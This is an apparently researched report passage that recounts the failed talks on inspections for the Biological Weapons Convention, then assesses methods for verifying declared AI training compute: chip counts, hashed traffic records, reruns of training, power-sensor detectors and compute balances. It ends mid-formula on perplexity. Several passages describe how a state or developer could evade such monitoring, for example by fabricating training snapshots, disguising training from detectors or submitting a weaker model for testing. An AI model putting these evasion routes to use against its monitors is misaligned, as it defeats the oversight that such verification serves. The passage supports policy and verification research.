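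Russia also continues to make accusations of its own. In June 2026 its Defence Ministry said newly declassified American documents were further evidence that Ukraine had violated the BWC in US-funded laboratories, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied dangerous pathogens. Public health laboratories study the same pathogens, so the map is not evidence of weapons work.

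A worker from a plague research centre in Siberia died in autumn 2026, and Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Nothing made public so far shows a link to weapons. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), reported that the United States asked Russia for details and received little information. In its complaint, the United States cited Russia's international health obligations.

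## The talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and why they failed

While inspectors were working in Iraq and Russia, the parties to the BWC tried to design permanent inspections that every member would accept, including members that nobody suspected of violations. Many governments wanted to start negotiating at the treaty's 1991 review conference. The United States doubted that any international body could verify the treaty and agreed only to a technical study, as Ward (2004) recounts in *The BWC Protocol*. Kenneth Ward was deputy head of the US delegation for most of the talks that followed, so he knows them well but also has a reason to defend the US position.

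### VEREX and the 21 measures

The study group, known as VEREX (for "verification experts"), examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. Twelve could be carried out from a distance, including declarations, satellite images, surveys of scientific publications and data on trade in equipment. For the other nine, inspectors would enter a facility, where they might interview staff, audit records or collect samples.

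VEREX found that combinations of measures worked better than single ones. A satellite image of a fermentation plant reveals little until somebody has declared what the plant is for, and the declaration itself does little to show the plant's purpose unless it can be compared with the equipment inside. UNSCOM later made its case against Al Hakam by combining evidence from import records, hospital purchasing and the design of the building.

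VEREX concluded that combined measures would help to strengthen the BWC, but warned that some of the technology was immature (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). Ward calls these results vague and inconclusive. They left room for disagreement, because a measure can strengthen a treaty even if it is unlikely to catch a violator.

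In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all BWC parties, to draft a legally binding agreement. Its mandate covered four subjects, and Ward says most of them were included to win the consent of particular governments. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance and better versions of the voluntary declarations that parties already exchanged. Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, insisted on measures to carry out Article X of the BWC, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. The group worked by consensus, so any participant could hold up the subjects it disliked until it got what it wanted on the others.

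The group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997 it worked on a shared text that marked disputed wording with square brackets, and in May 2001 the text still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a complete text of more than 200 pages with a compromise on each dispute. The United States rejected this draft protocol in July.

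### How the draft protocol would have worked

*The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) gives the clearest account of the rules, going through the draft article by article. All three were British academics who supported the draft, and Graham Pearson had previously run Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment.

Each state would first have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date when the BWC took effect for it, and its defensive work over the previous ten years. Every April, it would have declared the current sites that would be most useful to a weapons programme. These included larger biodefence facilities, laboratories with the highest containment level, certain vaccine plants, and places that did specified kinds of work with listed agents. A state more than six months late with an annual declaration would have lost access to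 all other states' declarations and later faced further penalties.

A new international organisation would have made up to 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 of these would have been "transparency visits" to declared sites chosen at random. Most of the rest would have gone to states that asked for technical help. No state would have received more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. Every state with declared sites would have received at least two in five years. A team of up to four people would have stayed no more than two days.

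Pearson and his colleagues assumed that states would declare about 2,500 sites in total. Ninety random visits a year would then reach 3.6 per cent of them. If every site had the same chance each year, the probability that a particular site received at least one visit in ten years would be

1 − (1 − 0.036)^10 ≈ 0.31.

In Iraq, UNSCOM's resident biologists visited each monitored site about once every 100 days on average. The random visits proposed in the draft protocol could therefore have encouraged honest declarations, but they would have had little chance of catching a short production run.

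If something in a declaration looked wrong, another state or the head of the new organisation could ask for an explanation. The two sides would exchange letters and then meet, and the questioned state could offer a visit. If it didn't offer a visit and the question was still open, the organisation's executive council could order one.

The procedure was weaker for a site that a state had not declared. Another state could ask for clarification, but the head of the organisation could only request a declaration. The draft protocol was therefore much better at checking whether declarations were correct than whether they were complete.

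A state with serious suspicions could have requested an investigation, the draft's version of a challenge inspection. The executive council's voting rules would have depended on the accusation.

| What the requesting state alleges | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| **Biological weapons used on its own territory** | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against |
| **Biological weapons used on another state's territory** | Goes ahead unless a majority vote against |
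| **Suspicious disease outbreak on its own territory** | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against |
| **Suspicious disease outbreak on another state's territory** | Goes ahead only if a majority vote in favour |
| **Prohibited work at a particular facility** | Goes ahead only if a majority vote in favour |

No single government could have blocked an investigation, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block one under the BWC itself. But the accuser would have needed to win a vote in the two kinds of case most like Sverdlovsk and Al Hakam, where the evidence lay on the suspected state's own territory.

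The draft provided for a form of managed access that favoured the host. The host had to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, but it negotiated with the inspectors over what they could see and had the final decision if they disagreed. On random visits, the host also decided how much access to give, and the inspectors could not take samples. A state with something to hide could therefore refuse access to part of a site, though the inspectors would record the refusal in their report.

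### Trial visits at real facilities

Several governments tested such visits during the talks. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) lists 11 trials that states reported between July 1996 and December 2000. Nine took place at industrial, pharmaceutical or vaccine facilities, in countries including Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Iran. The five Nordic countries ran one of these nine together, at a factory for biological medicines. Spain and Australia each ran one of the other two, at a biodefence facility.

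In *Allergic Reaction*, the American biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg counts 12 trials and reports that half involved more than one country or had foreign observers. Every trial led to the conclusion that visits without a specific accusation would increase confidence in compliance, and that hosts could protect confidential information.

The finding about confidentiality is the more convincing of the two, because the hosts were real organisations that knew which secrets to protect, but it is weaker evidence about visits from a team that includes a rival country's experts. The trials also could not show how well a visit would work against a state that was hiding something, since governments presumably volunteered sites with nothing to hide. Most of the governments that ran trials already supported visits. The United States submitted no official trial report, so its objections did not rest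 on a published test.

Other trials measured how many sites states would have to declare. The five Nordic countries counted about 50 between them, Italy about 40, and Canada between 30 and 50. These figures made the draft look manageable, but they were low because they excluded most laboratories and factories that could be misused.

### Could the draft protocol have caught a violator?

George W. Bush became president in January 2001, and his administration ordered a review that reportedly found 38 substantive problems with Tóth's text. On 23 and 24 July, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported using that text to finish the negotiations. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not accept it, even with changes.

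Mahley's first objection, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that the protocol would not detect cheating. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of sites that could be relevant, and the list changed constantly. Any declaration would cover only some of them, and inspectors would visit only some of those. Most visits would also be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

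Mahley thought the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1993 and has its own inspectors, had misled negotiators. Chemical weapons precursors are often toxic and corrosive, so plants that make them need recognisable equipment. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide complete information about biology.

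A hypothetical example shows why the two sides disagreed about the same visits. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 100 of them and receives seven random visits a year to the declared sites. Each declared site then has a 7 per cent chance of a visit each year. If a violator is equally likely to use any of the 10,000 sites, the chance that one of the year's visits reaches the violator's site is only 0.07 per cent.

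The draft's supporters replied that a violator would not choose a site at random. Doug MacEachin, the former CIA official, argued that a government would ideally hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, which would give it an excuse to buy equipment and materials. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors there, it would probably move the work to a secret site. It would then lose its excuse, and foreign intelligence agencies might notice the site. On this view, the visits could be useful even if they never found a weapon.

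Rosenberg also pointed out that Mahley was judging the draft by a standard nobody had expected it to meet. American officials call a treaty verifiable only if they can be highly confident of detecting a violation before it becomes a military threat. Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the protocol to meet this standard, but that greater openness could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat".

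Some of the draft's weaknesses also came from the United States. According to Rosenberg, US negotiators had insisted on exemptions for biodefence facilities, a ban on sampling during visits and host control of access. In 2001 the United States decided to oppose requiring any production plants other than those making vaccines to be declared, and then complained that the draft did not cover all relevant sites.

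The historical cases support parts of both arguments. A two-day visit might raise suspicions like those experts formed at Al Hakam and at Biopreparat's institutes, but UNSCOM needed much more than suspicions to obtain an admission. Moscow was also willing to admit experts to Biopreparat's institutes, which shows that the prospect of visitors does not always lead a violator to move its work elsewhere. Mahley was right that the protocol could not verify completeness. The case for it rested on deterrence, which the trial visits could not measure.

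### Commercial and biodefence secrets

Mahley's second objection was that visits would endanger innocent facilities. A factory's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment may be what makes the factory efficient. To protect such information, a company would have to hide so much that it might look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could exploit this by making a false accusation. The company could then clear its name only by revealing more.

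Pearson and his colleagues answered that a country with many declared sites would receive at most seven random visits a year. The US Food and Drug Administration alone made about 22,000 inspections a year. The draft protocol did not require declarations to include confidential business information, and it gave hosts more protection than the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors already visited American companies. Mahley had testified in 2000 that those inspections had not compromised sensitive information, and that he was confident of achieving the same protection for biology.

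The comparison with food and drug inspectors is only partly reassuring, because those inspectors work for the company's own government, while an international team might include citizens of a country with a competing industry. Experience under the chemical treaty addresses this worry better and suggests that the commercial risk was manageable.

American drug companies had opposed intrusive inspections for years, and the Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994 had hardened their views. Revill and colleagues quote the former UN inspector Nikita Smidovich, who thought the chemical industry had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over its role in chemical weapons. The biological industry felt no such guilt. Rosenberg accuses US officials of encouraging the companies' criticism and using it as cover for their own concerns. European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals,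 worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. By mid-2001 the American industry associations were avoiding a public position on Tóth's text. Industry opposition had helped to weaken the draft, but it probably did not decide the outcome.

Biodefence was the harder problem. Mahley said the United States had the most to lose because its programme was the largest of any country in the talks. An enemy could learn from detailed declarations which defences were weak, while exemptions would give a violator places to hide. Pearson and his colleagues replied that the draft did not require states to reveal vulnerabilities, that other countries with biodefence programmes were satisfied with it, and that the United States had itself asked for the exemptions.

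In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason the United States had rejected the protocol. The government said the work was defensive and lawful because it was meant to show what an enemy could do. But the BWC bans weapons designed to deliver biological agents for hostile use, and outsiders could not easily judge the purpose of a copied bomb. Inspectors who found similar work in another country would have considered it suspicious.

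These projects help explain the American fear of exposure. They also weaken Mahley's claim that he was mainly protecting innocent facilities from false accusations, because some questions visitors might have asked would have been reasonable.

Mahley thought that even limited visits threatened American secrets and that even unlimited visits would not catch violators, so no level of access was acceptable. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, verification required more transparency than security allowed. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation fits this well: the military and civilian uses of biotechnology are hard to tell apart, and the technology is widely integrated. But other governments with large drug industries and biodefence programmes accepted the draft, so the technology alone does not explain the American decision.

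### The dispute over export controls

Mahley's third objection concerned the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate their export controls on equipment and materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Some delegations wanted the protocol to abolish such arrangements. Mahley said the United States would not give up export controls that worked for a protocol it considered ineffective.

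The draft protocol did not require this. Under its article on transfers, states would have had to review their laws and, if necessary, regulate exports of agents, toxins and equipment. The article contained guidelines for sales and annual reports of total exports for four kinds of item, and governments could decide how to follow the guidelines. Rosenberg notes that it provided for optional consultations about disputes but no binding ruling. Pearson and his colleagues therefore accused Mahley of objecting to another delegation's speech instead of the draft text.

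This third objection was the weakest of the three as a criticism of the draft itself. It was more reasonable as a prediction, because the states that wanted to abolish the Australia Group had not given up and could still refuse their consent.

Under the proposal Ward describes, a government would have to allow an export if the buyer's country promised to use it peacefully. If the government refused, an expert panel could overrule it by majority vote. To prevent this, the government would have to convince the panel that the buyer was involved in prohibited work, which could mean revealing secret intelligence and how it had been obtained. Developing countries replied that existing controls were arbitrary and broke the promise of cooperation in Article X. The dispute reflected a real conflict within the BWC, which requires states both to prevent help to weapons programmes and to share peaceful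 biology as fully as possible.

### Would the talks have succeeded without the American rejection?

Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because several governments wanted things that Western states could not accept.

| | Main aims in the talks | View of the draft protocol in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Broad declarations, random visits and a strong organisation, as for chemical weapons | Wanted something stronger but supported the compromise |
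| **Russia** | Precise definitions and permitted quantities of agents | Complained that these were missing and opposed investigations of disease outbreaks |
| **China** | Fewer export controls and more help with development | Called the text one-sided on trade and also opposed outbreak investigations |
| **Iran** | An end to the Australia Group and a committee to oversee technical aid | Said there would be no protocol until the dispute over transfers was settled |

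Russia's proposals would have done the most damage to verification. Russia wanted the protocol to set quantities of dangerous agents below which a facility would count as compliant. Under Article I of the BWC, compliance depends on the purpose for which agents are held, so a fixed limit would have let a violator keep any amount below it. The draft protocol used thresholds only to make biodefence facilities report, in broad ranges, how much material they held.

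Russia at first also proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, should be able to authorise challenge investigations. It later suggested a long review that would exclude evidence from defectors, such as what Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek revealed about the Soviet programme. Ward suspects that Russia was protecting continuing weapons work. That is possible, but a government embarrassed by its past or worried about military secrets might have taken the same positions. Ward concedes that the motives of China and Iran were unclear.

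The Non-Aligned Movement and the Western states also disagreed about what visits were for. In 1999 the movement proposed that requests for technical help should take priority over random visits, which might have left no random visits in a year with many requests. Western delegates saw this as turning an arms control body into an aid agency. Many developing countries considered help against disease the main benefit of joining, and the draft gave them a cooperation committee and voluntary assistance visits.

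On 4 May 2001, a group of states including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the older text, which had many brackets marking disputed wording. Ward dates the failure of the compromise to this call. The civil-society network BWPP argues that the protocol was not almost finished in 2001, contrary to common belief, because so much of the older text was still in dispute.

Other evidence suggests that the talks had not yet failed. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the same session ended with applause. In July more than 50 states supported working from Tóth's text, which is hard to explain unless some signatories of the May statement had changed their position or had let others speak for them. Ward also acknowledges that chairmen's compromise texts had broken deadlocks in earlier talks on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, though he thinks the opposition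 was stronger this time.

Governments that supported the draft as a starting point had not committed to accepting the final version. Iran or Russia could have held out for changes until the last day. But neither had rejected the draft outright, and after the American announcement neither had to choose in public. Rosenberg had warned before the announcement that American silence was already shielding such governments from scrutiny. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that Cuba and Iran criticised the United States most harshly afterwards, while China and India made no individual public comment in the first days.

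Divisions within the West also contributed to the failure. European governments wanted a protocol much like the Chemical Weapons Convention, while American agencies disagreed among themselves from 1995 to 2000. Mahley later acknowledged that the protocol had never been a priority for senior US leaders. In 2010 he wrote that American agencies had studied other countries' proposals well enough to criticise them but had not done the work needed to propose alternatives. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote this admission as a sign that the talks failed partly for lack of effort.

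The United States ended the talks, but they might not have produced a protocol anyway. The states that objected to Tóth's text wanted weaker investigations or looser export controls, so further compromise would probably have made the text less useful for verification. Had the talks continued, they would most likely have led to either a modest protocol close to Tóth's version or several more years of argument.

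### From 2001 to December 2026

The Ad Hoc Group has not met since August 2001. Mahley had promised new ideas for strengthening the BWC, but Pearson and his colleagues predicted that, after such a long negotiation, other governments would reject anything the United States proposed. At the review conference that December, the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year. They never agreed to end the mandate, so the group still legally exists.

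For two decades the United States opposed new talks on a verification protocol. During that time, some states that had seemed to obstruct the earlier talks called loudly for talks to resume, perhaps because they could do so at little risk. The American position changed at the 2022 review conference, when the US delegation said it was willing to explore "possible verification measures". The parties then created a working group to strengthen the treaty, whose mandate allowed it to consider legally binding measures.

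The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) states that the new group does not change the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Besides verification, the new group has to deal with international cooperation, national laws and scientific developments, so progress on verification again depends partly on bargains over other subjects.

In 2022, Revill and colleagues suggested a less ambitious approach than a complete protocol. A new version of VEREX could examine tools that barely existed in 1993, such as methods for tracing the origin of a microbe and analysis of publicly available data. States could also write down procedures for handling complaints under Articles V and VI of the BWC. Either step would need more staff than the treaty's support unit, which then had three people.

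In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and develop an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data it would use or who would run it. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images much faster than the analysts VEREX had in mind. But the BWC still gives nobody the right to collect mandatory declarations, inspect a suspect factory or demand a company's records. Without such access, an AI system could identify suspicious sites but could rarely settle whether the suspicion was correct. Other governments would also have to trust the system's designers, and the United States had rejected the last attempt to agree on inspections.

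The working group was still negotiating the wording of its recommendations in 2026. According to CBW Events, delegates at its eighth session worked from a draft decision with agreed passages marked in green. Some analysts want the treaty's protections to cover a wider range of threats. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes among these attacks on agriculture and materiel, as well as risks that AI increases.

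On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the working group to act. He said that the BWC still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Any recommendations from the group will go to the 2027 review conference, which also decides by consensus.

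## Checking declared data centres: can compute be accounted for like growth media?

Unlike the BWC, the reference agreement would give monitors mandatory declarations to check and access to the declared sites. Before a training run above the compute threshold, a developer would state where the run will take place, how many chips it will use and for how long. Monitors would then have to establish that the run went as declared and that no secret run took place at the same data centre.

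### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four subgoals.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **1A** | The chips did the work that the developer declared | Network records, reruns of sampled training |
| **1B** | That work and the resulting model comply with the rules | Tests of the model |
| **2A** | Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Chip counts, power sensors |
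| **2B** | Nobody is using a large number of hidden chips | Satellites, supplier records, insiders |

Subgoals 1A and 1B cover whether a declaration is correct, and 2A and 2B cover whether it is complete. A state hiding violations will cheat where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. Small violations of different kinds can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by checking each subgoal against half the overall threshold. Finding hidden chips requires different methods from the other three subgoals, which all concern sites the verifier can enter.

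### Counting chips

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verifying AI agreements (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Under its proposal, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras.

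Nuclear inspectors already do something similar. Each nuclear facility sends the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material, which the agency uses to calculate a material balance. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an equivalent list for data centres, covering chips, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such lists. The reference agreement's secretariat would have that power, so the rating mostly reflects politics rather than any difficulty in counting the equipment.

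Inspectors could also check the lists against sales records, as UNSCOM did with growth media, with far fewer suppliers to ask. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The larger difficulty is the number of items. UNSCOM's biological database held 1,334 tagged pieces of equipment for all of Iraq, while a single large data centre may hold 100,000 chips. Inspectors would probably check the serial numbers of a random sample and visit several sites on the same day, so that an operator could not move chips between sites to have them counted twice.

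### Records that an operator cannot rewrite

A chip count does not show what the chips are doing. Inspectors also need logs, and a way to know that the operator has not altered them. Iraqi officials "recreated" delivery documents for growth media years after the supposed deliveries. A hash makes this kind of forgery much harder. It is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. An operator that hands over the hash of today's log commits itself to the contents without revealing them. If inspectors ask for the log a year later, they can compute its hash again and compare the two.

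*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on every cable between the chips and the outside world would hash the traffic and overwrite the places where an operator could hide a message, such as unused fields in data packets and the timing of each packet. Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither side would have to trust a processor built by the other. The inspecting side would receive only hashes.

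Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them, which a separate secure facility would examine. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 0.96.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on the amount of traffic, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

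Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device has limits. It would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out of the data centre through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself, and guards or cameras would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk. The operator would also have to store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement required. Baker and colleagues discuss recording the traffic between chips inside the data centre, which would reveal much more about the work but raises harder technical and security problems.

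### Rerunning training and testing the result

The most direct way to check a declared training run is to repeat part of it. Shavit proposed this for AI agreements in 2023, building on proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021. During the run, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and uses a hash to commit to the snapshot, the training data and the code. Inspectors later choose some of the intervals between snapshots at random. For each one, a trusted computer loads the earlier snapshot, repeats the declared training steps and checks whether the result is close to the later snapshot. Inspectors have to allow some error because tiny differences in arithmetic build up and usually prevent an exact match.

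Suppose that a run has 10,000 intervals and that the developer spent 5 per cent of them on something else. Rerunning 60 random intervals would include at least one false interval with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

Those 60 intervals are only 0.6 per cent of the run, but repeating them for a run on 100,000 chips would keep 600 trusted chips busy for as long as the original run lasted. More frequent snapshots would reduce this computation but increase the amount of data to store.

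The calculation assumes that a false interval always fails the check. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate snapshots that pass, and they list detecting such fakes as an open research problem. Even a perfect rerun confirms only that the declared training took place. A state hiding a training run would therefore do better to leave it out of the logs than to disguise it as part of a declared run.

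Inspectors could also test the finished model. The reference agreement does not cap what a model may do, so each side would mainly learn from the tests what the other had built. MIRI points out that a developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Comparing hashes of the weights would prevent this if inspectors could also see which weights were running on the developer's chips. Interpreting the results is harder, because AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators can develop tests for them. If a model were far better than its declared compute would suggest, the developer might have hidden some training or found a better algorithm.

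### Looking for work that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues describe three signs that chips are doing undeclared work: the declared work takes longer than it should, the chips use more electricity than that work requires, or the detailed pattern of their power use does not fit it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, had earlier suggested estimating a data centre's FLOP from its total energy use. They thought this rough estimate might reveal only large violations.

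*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the third sign on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (answering queries and sitting idle), and it flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training in one of five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

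These results are impressive, but a real data centre would be much harder to monitor. At the same false-alarm rate, separate detectors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson did not test that approach. The experiment used a very small model, and no operator adjusted its disguise to evade the detector. The experiment also treated all training as forbidden. Under the reference agreement, many large data centres would carry out declared training, so the sensors would have to distinguish one training run from another.

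The detector also depends on an accurate baseline. When Kimpson left a type of permitted work out of the baseline, the detector raised constant alarms, so the mistake was obvious. But if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the baseline, the detector can miss later training. UNSCOM faced a similar risk in Iraq, where equipment that the first team missed could later disappear unnoticed. While recording the baseline, inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips were doing.

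### Which tools are ready

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts by inspectors** | Possible almost immediately, according to MIRI | Reveal nothing about use |
| **Cloud companies' billing and usage records** | In use for commercial purposes | Do not cover chips that a developer owns |
| **Recording of network traffic** | Cankaya and colleagues have a design and expect a demonstration device to take a few months | Covers only what enters or leaves |
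| **Power sensors** | Kimpson's test worked on one chip | Nobody has shown that they work across a large data centre |
| **Reruns of training** | Baker and colleagues list open research problems | Fabricated snapshots might pass |
| **Tamper-resistant counters inside chips** | Years away | Existing counters are for debugging, and operators can reach them through the chip's software |

The ratings for billing records and built-in counters come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 mechanisms. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to spread widely enough.

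Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, and expect that monitors could prevent violations at declared sites because inspectors would have continuous physical access and could have the chips switched off whenever other methods left doubts. The two assessments are compatible, since Ansari asks whether the hardware can produce trustworthy evidence, while Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a fallback that doesn't need that evidence. But their analysis leaves out commercial and political drawbacks, and a government would be reluctant to shut down a data centre worth billions of dollars over a failed sensor. The fallback becomes less realistic the more often the technical checks leave doubts.

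### A balance for 90 days

If the checks worked, inspectors could draw up a material balance for compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits of cloud companies based on the same multiplication of chips, rate and time that gives the size of a single training run. For a declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents that run at 40 per cent of their peak rate for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is

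100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose that inspectors can match 95 per cent of this to declared work. The unexplained remainder is

0.05 × 3.1 × 10^26 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers, and more than some thresholds that researchers have proposed for treaties. It equals the output of 5,000 chips over the 90 days. The same amount would go undeclared if every chip ran at 42 per cent of its peak rate while the operator declared 40 per cent. Even if inspectors had counted every chip, they would therefore have to measure very accurately how heavily the chips were used.

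| | Growth media in Iraq | Compute in a declared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper limit on supply** | Imports, until Iraq learned to make its own | Number of chips × peak rate × time |
| **Permitted use** | Less than 200 kg a year in hospitals | Declared training and other declared work |
| **Gap that matters** | 17 of 39 tonnes | 5 per cent, or less in a larger data centre |
| **Evidence years later** | Purchase records and a missing quantity | Only what somebody recorded at the time |

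In some ways, compute is easier to account for than growth media. Chips last for years, so inspectors can recount them. The number of chips and the time available also limit the total compute, which in this example cannot exceed 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP even if every chip runs at its peak rate. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a factory for advanced AI chips. If they are right, a state could not get around this limit by secretly making more chips, the way Iraq made growth media from local ingredients.

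Inspectors would have to account for compute much more precisely than for growth media. More than 40 per cent of Iraq's growth media was missing, so UNSCOM's case would have held even if its figures had been wrong by several tonnes. In a data centre, a gap of 5 per cent could hide an entire training run. The same percentage gap could also hide more compute as the industry grows, since 5 per cent of the output of a million chips is ten times as much as 5 per cent of the output of 100,000.

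### Why monitoring has to be continuous

In 1995 UNSCOM could still show that growth media bought in 1988 was missing. Secret use of chips leaves no similar shortfall, because a chip used for a secret training run in March looks the same in April as one that sat idle. Old electricity bills might show that the chips were busy, but not what they were running.

The data centre in the example performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it would pass 10^25 FLOP in three days. UNSCOM's biologists visited each monitored site about once every 100 days on average, which would leave time for dozens of such runs between visits. Sensors and network recorders would therefore have to run continuously, and the agreement would need a rule for when they fail. The rule could require operators to switch off the affected chips until recording resumes. It could instead count every unrecorded hour as undeclared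 compute, which would give operators a strong reason to keep the equipment working.

Even perfect monitoring would cover only training done after the agreement took effect. Each country already has models that developers trained without committing to their logs or snapshots. A developer that kept good records could let inspectors repeat parts of an old training run, but many honest developers will have deleted snapshots to save storage. Chip purchases and cloud bills could set an upper limit on how much training a company had done, but they would not show which models it made.

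Models trained before the agreement pose a problem like the one Iraq created in 1991, when it destroyed its weapons without witnesses or usable records. A government could say it had deleted an old model, and nobody could confirm that it had not kept a copy. It could also pass off a model from a later, secret run as one trained before the agreement. To make that harder, both countries could hand over hashes of all their existing large models on the first day. Any model that turned up later without a matching hash would need an explanation. But a government could leave a model off the list and use it in secret for years, and the hashes would not reveal it.

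### Is compute the right thing to measure?

A compute threshold is useful only if training runs above it produce the models that governments worry about. Compute has the major advantage that inspectors can measure it from outside while a run is under way, but its link to capability keeps changing. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. Lowering the threshold would bring in more developers and require more precise measurements.

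Developers also do more of a model's training after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An agreement could count the compute used for reinforcement learning as part of the training run, but inspectors might find it hard to identify because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, as it does when it serves customers.

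Distillation is harder to cover. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can take far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Ansari lists it among the techniques that could get around existing thresholds. A country could distil a rival's public model without a training run above the threshold, and so without triggering any warning under the reference agreement.

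### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the tokens that actually came next, then

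log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

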